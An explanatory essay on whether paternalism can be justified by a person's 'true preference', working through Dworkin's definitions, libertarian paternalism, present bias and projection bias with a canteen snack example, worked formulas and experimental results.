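# Paternalism in the name of a person's one true preference

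## What is the argument for correcting people by their own true preference?

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Governments practise it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets or forbid swimming at a beach with no lifeguard on duty, and doctors do when they keep a bad diagnosis from a patient. Critics usually complain that paternalists substitute their own idea of a good life for the other person's.

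In the early 2000s some economists and lawyers began to defend a kind of intervention that seems to escape this complaint. They argued that people often fail to do what they really want. For example, people mean to save but spend the money, or mean to give up smoking but light another cigarette. In their view, somebody who helps people do what they really want imposes nothing on them. This defence works only if a person has a true preference and somebody else can find out what it is. The economists Krügel and Uhl (2023) doubt both conditions in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*.

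### Weak and strong paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another when:

1. the act (or the omission) interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
2. the first party goes ahead without the other's consent;
3. the first party's only reason is a belief that this will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

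An act can lack a person's consent without going against their will, since someone who doesn't know what is happening neither agrees nor refuses. Because Dworkin considers only whether the paternalist believes the act will help, a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient worry has acted paternalistically even if the patient ends up worrying more. Dworkin has most trouble with the condition that the act interferes with liberty. If a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, she acts for his good and without asking him, but the pills are hers, so it isn't obvious that she has limited his liberty.

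Dworkin also separates weak from strong paternalism. Weak paternalists interfere only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat the people's own ends. If a driver really prefers safety to convenience, a weak paternalist may make her wear a seatbelt. Strong paternalists also interfere when they think the ends themselves are mistaken. They would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really does care more about the wind in his hair than about safety. In another of Dworkin's examples, a man jumps out of a window. If he jumps because he expects to float down, he is mistaken about a fact, and a weak paternalist may stop him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, his mistake is at worst about values, and a weak paternalist must let him jump.

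In *Do Self-Committers Mind Commitment by Others?*, Uhl (2010) describes a weak paternalist as someone who commits another person to a plan that person had chosen. In his experiment, subjects named a time for coming to the laboratory the next morning, with more money for earlier times. Another subject could then bind them to that time, which was weak paternalism. Binding them to an earlier and better-paid time would have been strong paternalism.

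Whether one speaks of a person's ends or her plans usually makes no difference, but it does when she drops a plan. A plan reflects what she wanted when she made it, so Uhl's weak paternalist may hold her to something she no longer wants while still claiming to act in her name. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, would allow that claim in principle. He distinguishes judging a person by a standard inside her own evaluative point of view from judging her by one wholly outside it, and he counts her "true" or "ideal" self as inside. On this view, a true self can still be hers even if it disagrees with everything she is now asking for.

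### The apple and the chocolate

Economists commonly measure welfare by preference satisfaction, meaning that a person is better off when she gets what she ranks higher. Matson (2024), in *New Paternalism Meets Older Wisdom*, a critical history for a free-market think tank, describes how nineteenth-century writers such as Jevons and Edgeworth looked instead to pleasure and pain, which Edgeworth hoped to measure. Irving Fisher, and later Paul Samuelson, wanted an economics free of that psychology, so they inferred preferences from choices, taking a person who bought a pear to prefer it.

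Consumer sovereignty, the political counterpart of this idea, is the principle that consumers' own preferences, not a planner's opinion of them, should determine what consumers get. The preferences need not be wise, but consumers must have a ranking of their options for others to respect.

Suppose a woman who has just had lunch on Monday orders a snack for Friday afternoon, when she knows she will be hungry. She orders an apple. On Friday the canteen offers her the choice again, and she takes chocolate.

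Both of her choices concern the same snack at the same hour, and she learned nothing in between. Krügel and Uhl call it dynamic inconsistency when people make a plan for a later period and revise it when the period arrives, although they have no new information. Her change would need no explanation if she had heard on Thursday that the apples were mouldy, or if she had liked an apple on Monday and chocolate on Friday, since tastes for different days can differ. The example follows a field experiment that Read and van Leeuwen published in 1998, in which office workers chose snacks a week ahead. The experimenters then pretended to have lost the list and asked everyone to choose again on the spot. Workers changed their order more often if they were hungry when they placed it and full when they received it, or the other way round.

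Economists had known for decades that people could abandon their plans in this way. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time, choosing whatever looks best at the start. He showed that a consumer who is free to reconsider later will generally abandon the plan, even when his desires and means turn out exactly as he expected. The exception is a consumer who discounts all future dates at one constant rate. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who abandons his plan. To be rational, he only has to foresee the conflict with his later self. He can then bind his later self in advance, or choose a plan that his later self will follow.

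The conflict is awkward, though, for anyone who wants to serve the woman in the canteen. The instruction "give her what she prefers" means an apple if it refers to her preference on Monday and chocolate if it refers to her preference on Friday, and there is only one snack. Consumer sovereignty doesn't settle the matter either, because she has made two incompatible choices. A shop can sensibly follow her latest order, but the latest order is a less reliable guide to what people want in general. Strotz prefaced his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses tells his crew to tie him tighter if he begs for release, and few readers think the crew should have obeyed the later request.

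### The argument in four steps

There is a way out if one of the woman's two choices was a mistake. In that case she has given only one genuine order, and the canteen should carry it out. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Each person has one true preference about the matter in hand.
2. Some of the person's choices depart from it because of bias.
3. An outsider can tell which choices those are.
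4. Correcting those choices serves the person by the person's own standard.

In some cases all four are hard to deny. John Stuart Mill's example was a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's retelling, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody on the bank can warn him. He presumably wants to reach the other side alive. He doesn't know the bridge is damaged, the people on the bank can see that it is, and grabbing him gives him what he wants. If it turns out that he knew and meant to die, a cautious paternalist can let him go. The canteen case is harder because the woman isn't missing any information about apples or chocolate.

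She has one true preference only if there is a fact about what she wants on Friday that does not depend on when or how she is asked. That is a strong condition. People sometimes know what they will order when they walk into a restaurant, but Matson points out that at other times they decide only once the waiter is standing there, so they had no earlier preference for their choice to contradict. A defender can reply that the argument does not have to cover every choice, since someone with no settled view about lunch may still have a very settled wish not to be poor at seventy.

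Many economists assume that a person has a single true preference while also describing people as bundles of competing selves. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) call multiple selves a conventional assumption in their field and ask which self has normative authority. An economist who answers that the far-sighted self always has it is again assuming a single true preference.

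Calling a choice biased requires a standard of error beyond the fact that two choices differ. According to Matson, inconsistency attracted economists as a test because it looked neutral. If a woman says she prefers exercise to sleep and then sleeps through her alarms, an economist can call that an error without any opinion on the merits of exercise. But the test cannot locate the error. She may be failing to act on her real preference at seven in the morning, or she may have overstated her love of exercise the night before. The choice between the apple and the chocolate raises the same problem.

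So an outsider who wants to correct her must know why she changed her mind, not just that she did. In practice the outsider must usually know this about many people at once, since a canteen manager sets one rule for everybody. Some of the diners who drop the apple on Friday will regret it by evening. Others will have decided on Friday that Monday's order was a bit priggish, and will still think so later. The manager can't tell the two groups apart from their order forms and till receipts, which are identical.

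Finally, even if the diagnosis is correct, correcting her may not serve her by her own standard, because she may care about deciding for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point against any attempt to settle the matter by counting gains in health or income: if a person's good includes respect for her as an independent agent, an intervention can get her the better snack and still leave her worse off. And even if correcting her would serve her, it doesn't follow that anyone is entitled to do it. Dworkin thinks any sensible view must distinguish good that people ask for from good that others thrust upon them. The appeal to her own standard is supposed to help justify the intervention by making it resemble something she asked for. If on Monday she had asked the canteen to refuse her any chocolate on Friday, the resemblance would be close, and one could say that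 the manager was acting with her consent, but she only ordered an apple.

### Why the argument won over economists

In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended paternalism to economists. They began by conceding that many economists are libertarians who treat the word as a term of abuse. They rejected the belief behind this hostility, that people nearly always choose in their own best interest, as testable and obviously false.

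Thaler and Sunstein also argued that one cannot simply leave people alone. Suppose the director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could choose an order that makes them better off, a random order, or one that makes them as obese as possible, and Thaler and Sunstein ask who would recommend anything but the first. Putting the fruit before the desserts also does not coerce anybody.

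The argument depends on what "better off" means. Thaler and Sunstein say that people sometimes make inferior choices, which they would change if they had "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower". An economist could accept this test fairly easily, because preferences remain the measure of welfare. The planner still defers to the chooser, but as she would be without certain limitations. Economists were also used to justifying intervention by market failure, as with pollution, where each person's sensible decision adds up to a bad result for everyone. Matson describes the new paternalists as adding a theory of decision-making failure, in which individuals do badly by their own subjective standards.

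Thaler and Sunstein cite a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea of workplace pension plans, where initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent once employees were in the plan unless they opted out. Very few then left, which Thaler and Sunstein read as a sign that the arrangement suited people. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because they accept that inertia may be the main reason people stick with a default, and inertia would keep unwilling savers in the plan too. Their stronger evidence is that where employers match contributions, most employees who must sign up for themselves eventually do. They acknowledge that automatic enrolment may still harm some people, such as those who are very short of cash.

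Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalism" more widely than Dworkin does. They call a policy paternalistic if its designers choose it in order to influence people's choices for the better, whether or not it interferes with anyone's liberty. Dworkin remarks that replacing their "paternalism" with "benevolence" would lose nothing important. A rearranged fruit counter may well fail his first condition, and then it is not paternalism in his sense. The argument from true preferences could still be harmful, because its standard of "better off" doesn't depend on how gentle the means are. Matson lists sugar taxes and an outright ban on trans fats among the measures that writers in this tradition have defended as making people better off by their own standards.

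The problem with the test is its last clause, about willpower. One can add information and cognitive ability without first taking a side between Monday's choice and Friday's. If the woman had believed that the chocolate was sugar-free, one could correct the belief and see what she did. But to say that she lacked willpower on Friday is already to assume that the chocolate was a temptation and the apple was what she really wanted. Someone who thought she truly wanted the chocolate would say that she sensibly ignored a silly order.

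Thaler and Sunstein write that people exhibit dynamic inconsistency, valuing present consumption much more than future consumption, and continue: "In other words, people have self-control problems". They present this as a restatement, but inferring a lack of self-control from the inconsistency requires a theory. Here it is the theory of present bias, which holds that the pull of immediate reward distorts the later choice.

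Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, compares such interventions to a GPS device, which helps people get where they want to go. The comparison suits the man on the bridge. But a GPS needs the driver to enter a destination, and the woman in the canteen has two. Thaler and Sunstein raise a further difficulty themselves in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), where they say that people's preferences are often ill-formed and bound to respond to defaults and framing. They offer this as a reason why some influence is unavoidable, which is fair, but it also makes it less likely that people have a finished preference for the planner to serve.

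### One aim or inner conflict

Krügel and Uhl think this argument relies on an "Aristotelian" view of the person, on which each person is a unitary decision maker with one coherent set of preferences and one aim. They call this aim the person's "true rationale (or telos)", where telos is Greek for end or purpose. On the rival "Heraclitean" view, inner conflict is basic to human life, and researchers should study how people deal with it. Krügel and Uhl take both names from Moldoveanu and Stevenson's *The self as a problem* (2001).

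The economist Thomas Schelling told a story about himself that fits the second picture. As a boy he saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket fewer. A warm boy made that decision each evening, but a cold boy woke in the night, too cold to get the blanket, and swore to put it back the next day. At the next bedtime the warm boy chose again, and he always left the blanket off.

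Schelling thought of this as a disagreement between two boys, though one can also treat it as one boy's nightly mistake about how cold the room would get. The Heraclitean view allows for mistakes, and Krügel and Uhl do not deny that people sometimes mispredict their own tastes, but they argue that a disagreement is not by itself evidence of a mistake. An outsider who brought in a blanket would be siding with the cold boy.

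The Aristotelian view used to be a reason for leaving people alone. Krügel and Uhl associate this older attitude with the dictum, from a 1977 paper by George Stigler and Gary Becker, that you can't argue about taste. If each person has one set of preferences and acts on it, then her choices show what she wants, and an outsider who disagrees merely has different tastes. The woman who takes chocolate wanted chocolate, and the outsider has no other preference of hers to appeal to.

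Behavioural economists kept the assumption that each person has one true preference, but added biases to make the theory more realistic. The theory had protected people from paternalism by assuming that they choose what they want, and bias breaks that link. A person's choices may now misrepresent her true preference, and others can use that preference as a standard to judge her choices mistaken. In Krügel and Uhl's example, a formula that economists had used to describe how consistent people discount the future becomes a benchmark that actual people fail to meet. If economists had instead given up the assumption of one true preference, they would have had no such benchmark.

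An economist can believe that people are biased without wanting to correct them, because she may think their mistakes are theirs to make. But Krügel and Uhl find a curious lapse in economists' caution. Economists usually worry about what Friedrich Hayek called the pretence of knowledge when somebody proposes to plan for a whole society. They seem to worry much less when somebody proposes to say what one individual really wants, even though that person has just chosen two different things.

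Krügel and Uhl object that economists have two theories of bias, which can give opposite answers about what the woman truly prefers. According to present bias, she truly prefers the apple, while according to projection bias, she truly prefers the chocolate. An outsider can seldom tell which theory explains a real change of mind. As long as economists assume that she has only one true aim, they argue, "almost any paternalistic intervention is justifiable", because anyone who dislikes one of her choices can pick the theory that makes it a mistake.

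## Why does present bias make the earlier plan the true preference?

Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. A woman with present bias can compare next week's pleasures fairly with next month's drawbacks, but when next week arrives she gives the pleasures more weight than she had planned to. Economists who explain the Friday chocolate this way trust Monday's order because on Monday the snack and its after-effects both lay in the future, so neither got the extra weight.

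### The formula

Strotz showed that people who discount at one constant rate keep to their plans. Suppose a man cares 1 per cent less about each day than about the day before it. He cares 1 per cent less about day 101 than about day 100 whether he compares them now or on day 100, so the passing of time alone never changes his mind. Economists call this exponential discounting, and for much of the twentieth century they assumed everyone did it.

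The usual alternative comes from a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak. As Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, point out, Phelps and Pollak were writing about generations, not about one person's life. In the 1990s David Laibson applied their formula to a single person at successive times, most famously in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). Two years later the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, introduced the term "present-biased preferences" for what the formula describes. It looks like this:

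U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how well things go for a person now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the same measure for later periods. The factor δ is ordinary steady discounting. The factor β multiplies every future period once, however far away it is. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. If β is below 1, whichever period is the present gets extra weight, so Friday gets it only once it arrives. Economists also call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, because it approximates a hyperbolic curve that psychologists had fitted to animals' choices.

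Invented numbers can illustrate the canteen case. The chocolate gives the woman 10 units of pleasure when she eats it and 6 units of harm later, while the apple gives her 5 units of pleasure and no harm. β is 0.7, and there is no other discounting. On Monday all the pleasure and harm are in the future, so β applies to both. The chocolate is worth 0.7 × (10 − 6) = 2.8 and the apple 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so she orders the apple. On Friday the pleasure is immediate, so β applies only to the later harm. The chocolate is now worth 10 − 0.7 × 6 = 5.8 and the apple 5, so she takes the chocolate.

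O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, use arithmetic to argue that people discount like this. If Johnny discounts exponentially and cares 1 per cent less about tomorrow than about today, then he cares only 2.6 per cent (0.99³⁶⁵) as much about a day one year from now as about today. Nobody is that impatient about next year, but a 1 per cent preference for today over tomorrow is not unusual. So people must do much of their discounting between now and the very near future.

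### Naive and sophisticated people

O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they expect their later selves to share their current preferences, and sophisticated if they predict their later preferences correctly. If the woman is naive, she orders the apple on Monday and expects to eat it on Friday. If she is sophisticated, she orders the apple but suspects that she will end up with chocolate, so she might like the canteen to hide the chocolate.

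Sophistication doesn't always help. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has a coupon for one film on one of the next four Saturdays. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. β is one half. A naive person plans to wait for the last film, but goes on the third Saturday because 8 now beats half of 13. A sophisticated person foresees this, so he knows that on the second Saturday he would settle for the film worth 5, since waiting would get him only half of 8. On the first Saturday he is therefore choosing between 3 now and half of 5 later, and he goes to the worst film of the four.

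This is about as good a case for outside help as the theory offers. On each of the four Saturdays he prefers the last film to the first. Someone who kept the coupon for him until week four would leave him better off by his preferences on all four Saturdays, and wouldn't need to decide which of those preferences were the true ones. The canteen is different because the woman prefers the chocolate on Friday but didn't on Monday.

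### The long-run criterion and the tax

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge cases like the canteen by adding a fictitious period 0, in which the person has nothing to decide and weights all later periods equally. This sets β to 1 in the formula, so the chocolate is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the apple 5. By this standard, taking the chocolate was a mistake.

The woman's order for Friday counts as her true preference only because she made it in advance, when she had no immediate pleasure at stake. She isn't wiser on Monday than on Friday, since on Monday she would also grab chocolate if somebody offered it for that day.

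Setting β to 1 also leaves δ unchanged, so it permits a good deal of impatience. Imagine a second woman who always counts later harm to her health at 70 per cent. For her the chocolate scores 5.8 and the apple 5 on both days (leaving aside the few days' wait), so she orders chocolate on Monday and eats it on Friday. She suffers the same harm from it as the first woman, but only the first woman has made a mistake, so defenders can fairly say that they aren't enforcing a diet.

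The same reasoning yields a tax. On Friday the first woman counts only 4.2 of the chocolate's later cost of 6. A tax that she feels at once can put back the missing part:

(1 − β) × 6 = 0.3 × 6 = 1.8

With the tax, the chocolate is worth 10 − 1.8 − 4.2 = 4 to her, so she again chooses the apple, which is worth 5. Any tax above 0.8 would have changed her mind, but 1.8 also gives the right result for people who like chocolate more. For a woman who gets 12 from the chocolate, it is worth 12 − 6 = 6 by the long-run criterion, so she should have it. With the tax, it is still worth 12 − 1.8 − 4.2 = 6 to her on Friday, and she buys it, whereas a tax of 4 would have stopped her.

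Economists call the later cost an internality, by analogy with the externality that a factory imposes on its neighbours. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, calculate such a tax for potato chips. Their tax is higher than the one above because they assume that the buyer feels the loss of money later, when she has less for other things, and so discounts the tax too. If the two snacks had the same price, the tax would have to be about 2.6 to count as 1.8 in her decision.

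No single tax suits everybody, since people differ in β. O'Donoghue and Rabin reply that a small tax does little harm to people with perfect self-control, because it deters only those who barely wanted the chips. It does more good for people with present bias, because it stops the purchases that harm them most. In one of their calculations, if the later harm to health is valued at twice the price and half of the population has a β of 0.9, the best tax is about 15 per cent of the price.

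They also propose a "sin licence". The government sets a high tax on chips and sells a one-cent licence that exempts the holder from the tax in future. People who today want to eat chips next month will buy the licence, and the others will stay away from chips. The scheme lets each person's earlier preference decide.

Economists have used present bias to defend other measures too. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a pension plan, Save More Tomorrow, in which workers agree now to save part of their future pay rises. Crawford (2014) reports in *Now or Later?* that 78 per cent of workers at one employer joined, and that their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent over 40 months. Ericson and Laibson also list compulsory pensions, school attendance laws and limits on payday loans, which one can justify as protection against present bias.

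Present bias can also explain why automatic enrolment in pension plans works, since a naive person can put off a tedious form for years while always meaning to fill it in next week. But Ericson and Laibson think defaults also work because some employees are confused, some forget, and some take the default as their employer's advice. So the success of a default is weak evidence that present bias had kept people from saving.

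O'Donoghue and Rabin deny that any of this means "anything goes", because a paternalist has to say who makes which error and how large it is. Given β and the later cost, one can say that a tax of 1.8 is right and a tax of 4 is too much. But these figures depend on first treating Friday's extra appetite as an error.

### What justifies setting β to 1?

Phelps and Pollak applied the formula to generations, where a β below 1 meant that each generation favoured itself over its descendants. One might call that selfish, but it is hardly a mistake about what the generation wanted. The formula is the same for a single person, so anyone who treats the earlier plan as the true preference has to explain why a low β is an error in that case.

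O'Donoghue and Rabin defend the earlier plan roughly by counting how many of the person's successive selves prefer it. Some economists prefer a stricter test, on which one outcome is better than another only if none of these selves would object. O'Donoghue and Rabin find this too strict, because a single self can block a comparison on which nearly all the others agree. Their paper on sin goods describes present bias as people's taste for immediate gratification "that they disagree with at every other moment of their lives". The woman wants the apple from Monday to Thursday, and wants the chocolate only at the counter on Friday. Ericson and Laibson report a similar defence, that the long-run preferences are the ones that persist.

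That has some force, but the vote is a bit odd. The only self outvoted is the one who will eat the snack, and the size of the majority depends on how early the canteen takes orders. One would also expect the woman's preference for the apple to persist until Friday, because until then she gives up nothing by holding it.

Defenders can also point to what people say about their plans. Crawford observes that people often say they will give up smoking or start saving next month, but hardly anyone plans to eat more doughnuts or exercise less next year. He also cites an experiment in which 66 per cent of people chose a lowbrow film, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, to watch that evening, but only 29 per cent chose one for a date more than a week away.

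People's plans are consistently more virtuous than their later choices, which wouldn't happen if they changed their minds at random. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006) therefore have some reason to say, in *Optimal sin taxes*, that people may eat too much fatty food "by their own reckoning". But the pattern doesn't show which reckoning is correct. People may plan to watch *Schindler's List* because they truly want to see it, or because they like to think of themselves as people who would. Crawford himself reminds his audience that economists got to define "bias".

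If the woman wishes on Saturday that she had taken the apple, her regret seems to confirm that the chocolate was a mistake. Lecouteux (2015, *In Search of Lost Nudges*) doubts this sort of evidence. He imagines a man called Oscar who saves little when young and regrets it in retirement. Oscar's regret proves that his younger self made a mistake only if the two share the same true preferences, the old man judges the matter correctly, and young Oscar was rationally required to make choices he would never want to revise. Lecouteux thinks the old man may well judge badly. He is living on a small pension and the pleasures of his youth are over, so he may give those pleasures too little weight.

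The same problem arises in the canteen. By the long-run criterion, the woman who gets 12 from the chocolate was right to eat it. But on Saturday the 12 is gone and she still has the cost of 6 to bear. If past pleasures count for little with her, she will regret the chocolate too, so judging her choice by her regret would contradict the long-run criterion.

Perhaps the best evidence that the earlier plan is the true preference is a person's wish to be bound by it. Laibson showed that present-biased people have a motive to restrict their own later choices, for instance by putting money where they cannot quickly get it out. If the woman asks on Monday for someone to lock the chocolate away, her request is stronger evidence than a stated preference alone. Some people do accept such restrictions, though few will pay much for them. But we learn very little when someone doesn't ask, because a naive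 woman expects to eat the apple anyway and sees no need for a lock. Demand for commitment also doesn't closely match measured inconsistency. Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, mentions an experiment in which people's measured inconsistency explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in their demand for commitment.

### Other reasons for favouring the present

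Ericson and Laibson call the general tendency "present-focused preferences" rather than a "bias", because calling it a bias assumes that the behaviour is a mistake. People have such preferences if they are more likely to choose an immediate pleasure than they would be if everything were delayed by the same amount. Present bias is one explanation of this behaviour. In several others, people's underlying preferences never conflict, or people don't want to commit themselves, even though an observer may see them choose one thing in advance and another on the spot.

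Suppose people take a reward today because a promised reward may never arrive. If they don't know how reliable the promise is, they can discount the near future steeply and the far future gently, as someone with present bias would. But they have no self-control problem, and they would always rather keep their options open. An outsider who corrected for present bias by setting β to 1 would be overruling a sensible precaution.

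Or suppose that the woman finds it unpleasant to resist chocolate in front of her. On Monday she wants it out of the canteen, and on Friday, if it's there, she may eat it to end the struggle. Ericson and Laibson count such preferences as consistent, because on both days she agrees about what she would want with the chocolate in view and what she would want without it. She still wants commitment, and may want it even if she would have resisted. Another explanation is that people don't foresee the future clearly. They need better information, which restricting their access to chocolate would not give them.

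Experiments often fail to separate these possibilities. According to Sprenger, researchers have mostly asked people to make two kinds of choices on the same day, one between a reward now and a reward later, and the other between two future rewards. A person who is more patient in the second choice may still carry out her plan when the time comes. Relatively few researchers have gone back to see whether people change their minds. Sprenger finds the evidence for such changes more convincing for choices about food or work than for choices about money, where doubts about getting paid can produce the same pattern.

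### Discounting a person one will hardly know

Lecouteux's more radical objection is that even if people do discount the future unevenly and abandon their plans as a result, they need not be irrational. He relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, meaning the memories, values, desires and so on that a person shares with her earlier and later selves. Connectedness comes in degrees and fades with time. If a man of 25 will share little with himself at 70, then on Parfit's view reason doesn't require him to care about himself at that age as much as he cares about himself next year.

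Lecouteux gives young Oscar a respectable motive for saving little. Oscar wants to give money to fight poverty, and he expects to lose interest in charity as he grows older and richer. So he gives a lot and leaves the saving to later selves with whom he doesn't identify. He may regret this when he is old, but it's hard to say what mistake he made.

Lecouteux also offers a formula, in which k is the share of a person's values and desires that carries over from one year to the next. (He writes β for this, but it has nothing to do with present bias.) A euro given to her self n years away is then worth kⁿ to her today. He concludes that she discounts between year n and the following year by the factor 1 − kⁿ(1 − k). With k at 0.9, the factor is 0.9 between this year and next, and 0.9985 between years 40 and 41. She would therefore be happy for her self in year 40 to save for year 41, but she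 declines to save today.

This step is flawed. If a euro received in year n is worth kⁿ to her now and one received a year later is worth kⁿ⁺¹, the second is worth k times the first, however large n is. This is exponential discounting, so she would keep to her plans. Lecouteux gets a changing factor because he looks at the difference between the two values, which shrinks only because both values do.

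His conclusion can still hold if connectedness fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards. Suppose half of what a woman cares about lasts all her life, and the other half fades by a fifth each year. Next year's self now counts for 90 per cent as much as this year's, while her self in year 11 counts for 98 per cent as much as her self in year 10. If connectedness fades in the same way from year 10 onwards, then once she reaches year 10, her self in year 11 will count for only 90 per cent as much, and she may drop her plan to save without having made any mistake.

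A defender of the long-run criterion can reply that connectedness changes too slowly to explain present bias. Ericson and Laibson cite an experiment on tedious tasks in which people discounted by 6 per cent over a few hours, 9 per cent over a day and 13 per cent over a week, but a person's connectedness to their later self does not fall by 6 per cent in a few hours. The explanation also fails if the chocolate harms the woman decades from now, because her elderly self is practically as distant on Monday as on Friday. If she cared little about that self, she would have ordered the chocolate in the first place.

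Lecouteux's objection is stronger for pensions, where the selves are decades apart. He accepts that one might protect old Oscar from young Oscar, roughly as one protects one person from another, but then one can no longer claim to be giving young Oscar what he wants. The defender can concede this and still argue that it doesn't explain why a man resolves every January to start saving in the spring and then puts it off every spring, since his retired self is no more a stranger to him in spring than in January.

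Rizzo and Whitman, who are otherwise critics of paternalism, admit in *Present Bias and Time Preference* that such a man may be failing to learn. They think people are often still negotiating between a wish to indulge and a wish to wait, and that a broken plan can be part of working out what they want. But someone who repeatedly makes and breaks the same plan may be wrong about what he will do. That would be a mistake by anyone's standard, since he predicts that he will save and he doesn't. Correcting this naivety doesn't require setting β to 1, however. Once he knows that he will never start in the spring, he may sign up for automatic saving today or decide that he would rather spend the money.

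## Why does projection bias make the later desire the true preference?

People can be wrong about what they will want, not only about what they will do, like the man who always means to start saving in the spring. Some economists explain the Friday chocolate this way. The woman had just eaten lunch when she ordered the apple, and people who are full find it hard to imagine how much they will want chocolate when they are hungry. Economists call this mistake projection bias, because people project their current tastes onto the future. On this explanation, her mistake was Monday's order, and Friday's choice shows what she really wanted for Friday.

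### Predicting one's own hunger

Preferences are state-dependent if they vary with a condition such as hunger, fatigue or the weather. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) write the value a person gets from consumption as u(c, s), where c is what she consumes and s is her state. The state can change quickly, like hunger, or slowly, like addiction to cigarettes.

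On Monday the woman is full and has to predict how much she will enjoy each snack when she is hungry. Loewenstein and his co-authors assume that her prediction falls somewhere between the right answer and what she would feel in her current state:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the current state

If α is 0, she predicts correctly. If α is 1, she thinks her tastes won't change at all.

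Suppose that when she is hungry, chocolate is worth 10 to her and an apple 7. When she is full, chocolate is worth only 2 and an apple 6. With α at 0.5, her predictions on Monday are:

chocolate: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

apple: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5

So she orders the apple. On Friday she is hungry and values the chocolate at 10 and the apple at 7, so she changes her order. If the canteen had held her to the apple, she would have lost 3.

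She was right on Monday that she would like chocolate more by Friday, but she underestimated the increase. With a milder bias (α below 3/7, or about 0.43), she would have correctly ordered chocolate. Her mistake also depends on hunger affecting the two snacks differently. If hunger added the same amount to her enjoyment of both, she would underestimate that enjoyment but still pick the right snack. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) prove more generally that a person with this bias keeps to her plans if her state never changes the difference in value between any two options.

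The formula averages hungry and full enjoyment, so it also requires a common scale for them. Suppose we double both hungry values, to 20 and 14. She would make the same choice on Friday, but on Monday she would predict 11 for the chocolate and 10 for the apple, and order the chocolate. We can't tell from her choices in each state which scale is right. Krügel and Uhl recall that Schelling, who told the story of the boy and the blanket, doubted whether one could compare utility between a person's alternating selves at all.

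### Monday's order as a forecast

According to this theory, the woman wants only one thing on Monday, which is to get whatever she will like best on Friday. Her order is a forecast, and on Friday she finds out whether it was right. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) state the principle behind this in *Predicting Hunger*: the preferences that should count are "those that will prevail when the consequences occur".

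Treating the later desire as the true preference is often sensible. Loewenstein and his co-authors mention people who plan a summer holiday in the cold of winter and choose somewhere too hot. If one of them is miserable on the beach in August, when she has to live with the choice, it would be silly to tell her that she is getting what she truly wants because heat sounded lovely in January.

O'Donoghue and Rabin helped develop both this theory and the defence of the earlier plan under present bias. The two positions are consistent because they concern different mistakes. A person with present bias really does want different things at different times, while a person with projection bias has consistent preferences and would have ordered the chocolate on Monday if she had foreseen how hungry she would be.

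But an economist has to put those consistent preferences into the model before it can show any mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues say in their working paper that they begin both the general model and each application by specifying how true tastes change. The woman's choices alone don't show that on Monday she was trying to pick what she would want on Friday, because she might have been trying to get herself to eat an apple.

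### Snacks, cigarettes and coats

In the experiment behind the canteen example, Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to people at various workplaces in Amsterdam. The healthy options were an apple or a banana, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts, a Mars bar or a Snickers. Half of the workers ordered just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. Read and van Leeuwen told the workers at which of these times the snack would come, so the workers could allow for how hungry they would be then.

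When the experimenters came back a week later and let everyone choose again, they behaved as though nobody had recorded the earlier orders. If anyone asked, they showed a list with only names on it. Krügel and Uhl are mistaken that the experimenters claimed to have lost the orders. The table below gives the results for the 200 workers, 50 in each group. Its last column is calculated from the rates at which people switched.

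| When ordering | When the snack came | Ordered an unhealthy snack | Took an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | about 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | about 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | about 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | about 70% |

People's current hunger affected what they ordered for the following week, which is evidence of projection bias. Among those ordering for an afternoon when they expected to be hungry, 78 per cent of people who were already hungry chose something unhealthy, compared with 56 per cent of those who were full. Present bias doesn't explain this difference, because everyone was ordering a week ahead. People did partly allow for their future hunger. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the choices of the groups whose hunger was the same both times as true preferences, which would mean 78 per cent choosing something unhealthy when hungry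 and 26 per cent when full. On that basis, full workers who expected to be hungry made 30 points of the 52-point adjustment between these figures, and hungry workers who expected to be full made 36.

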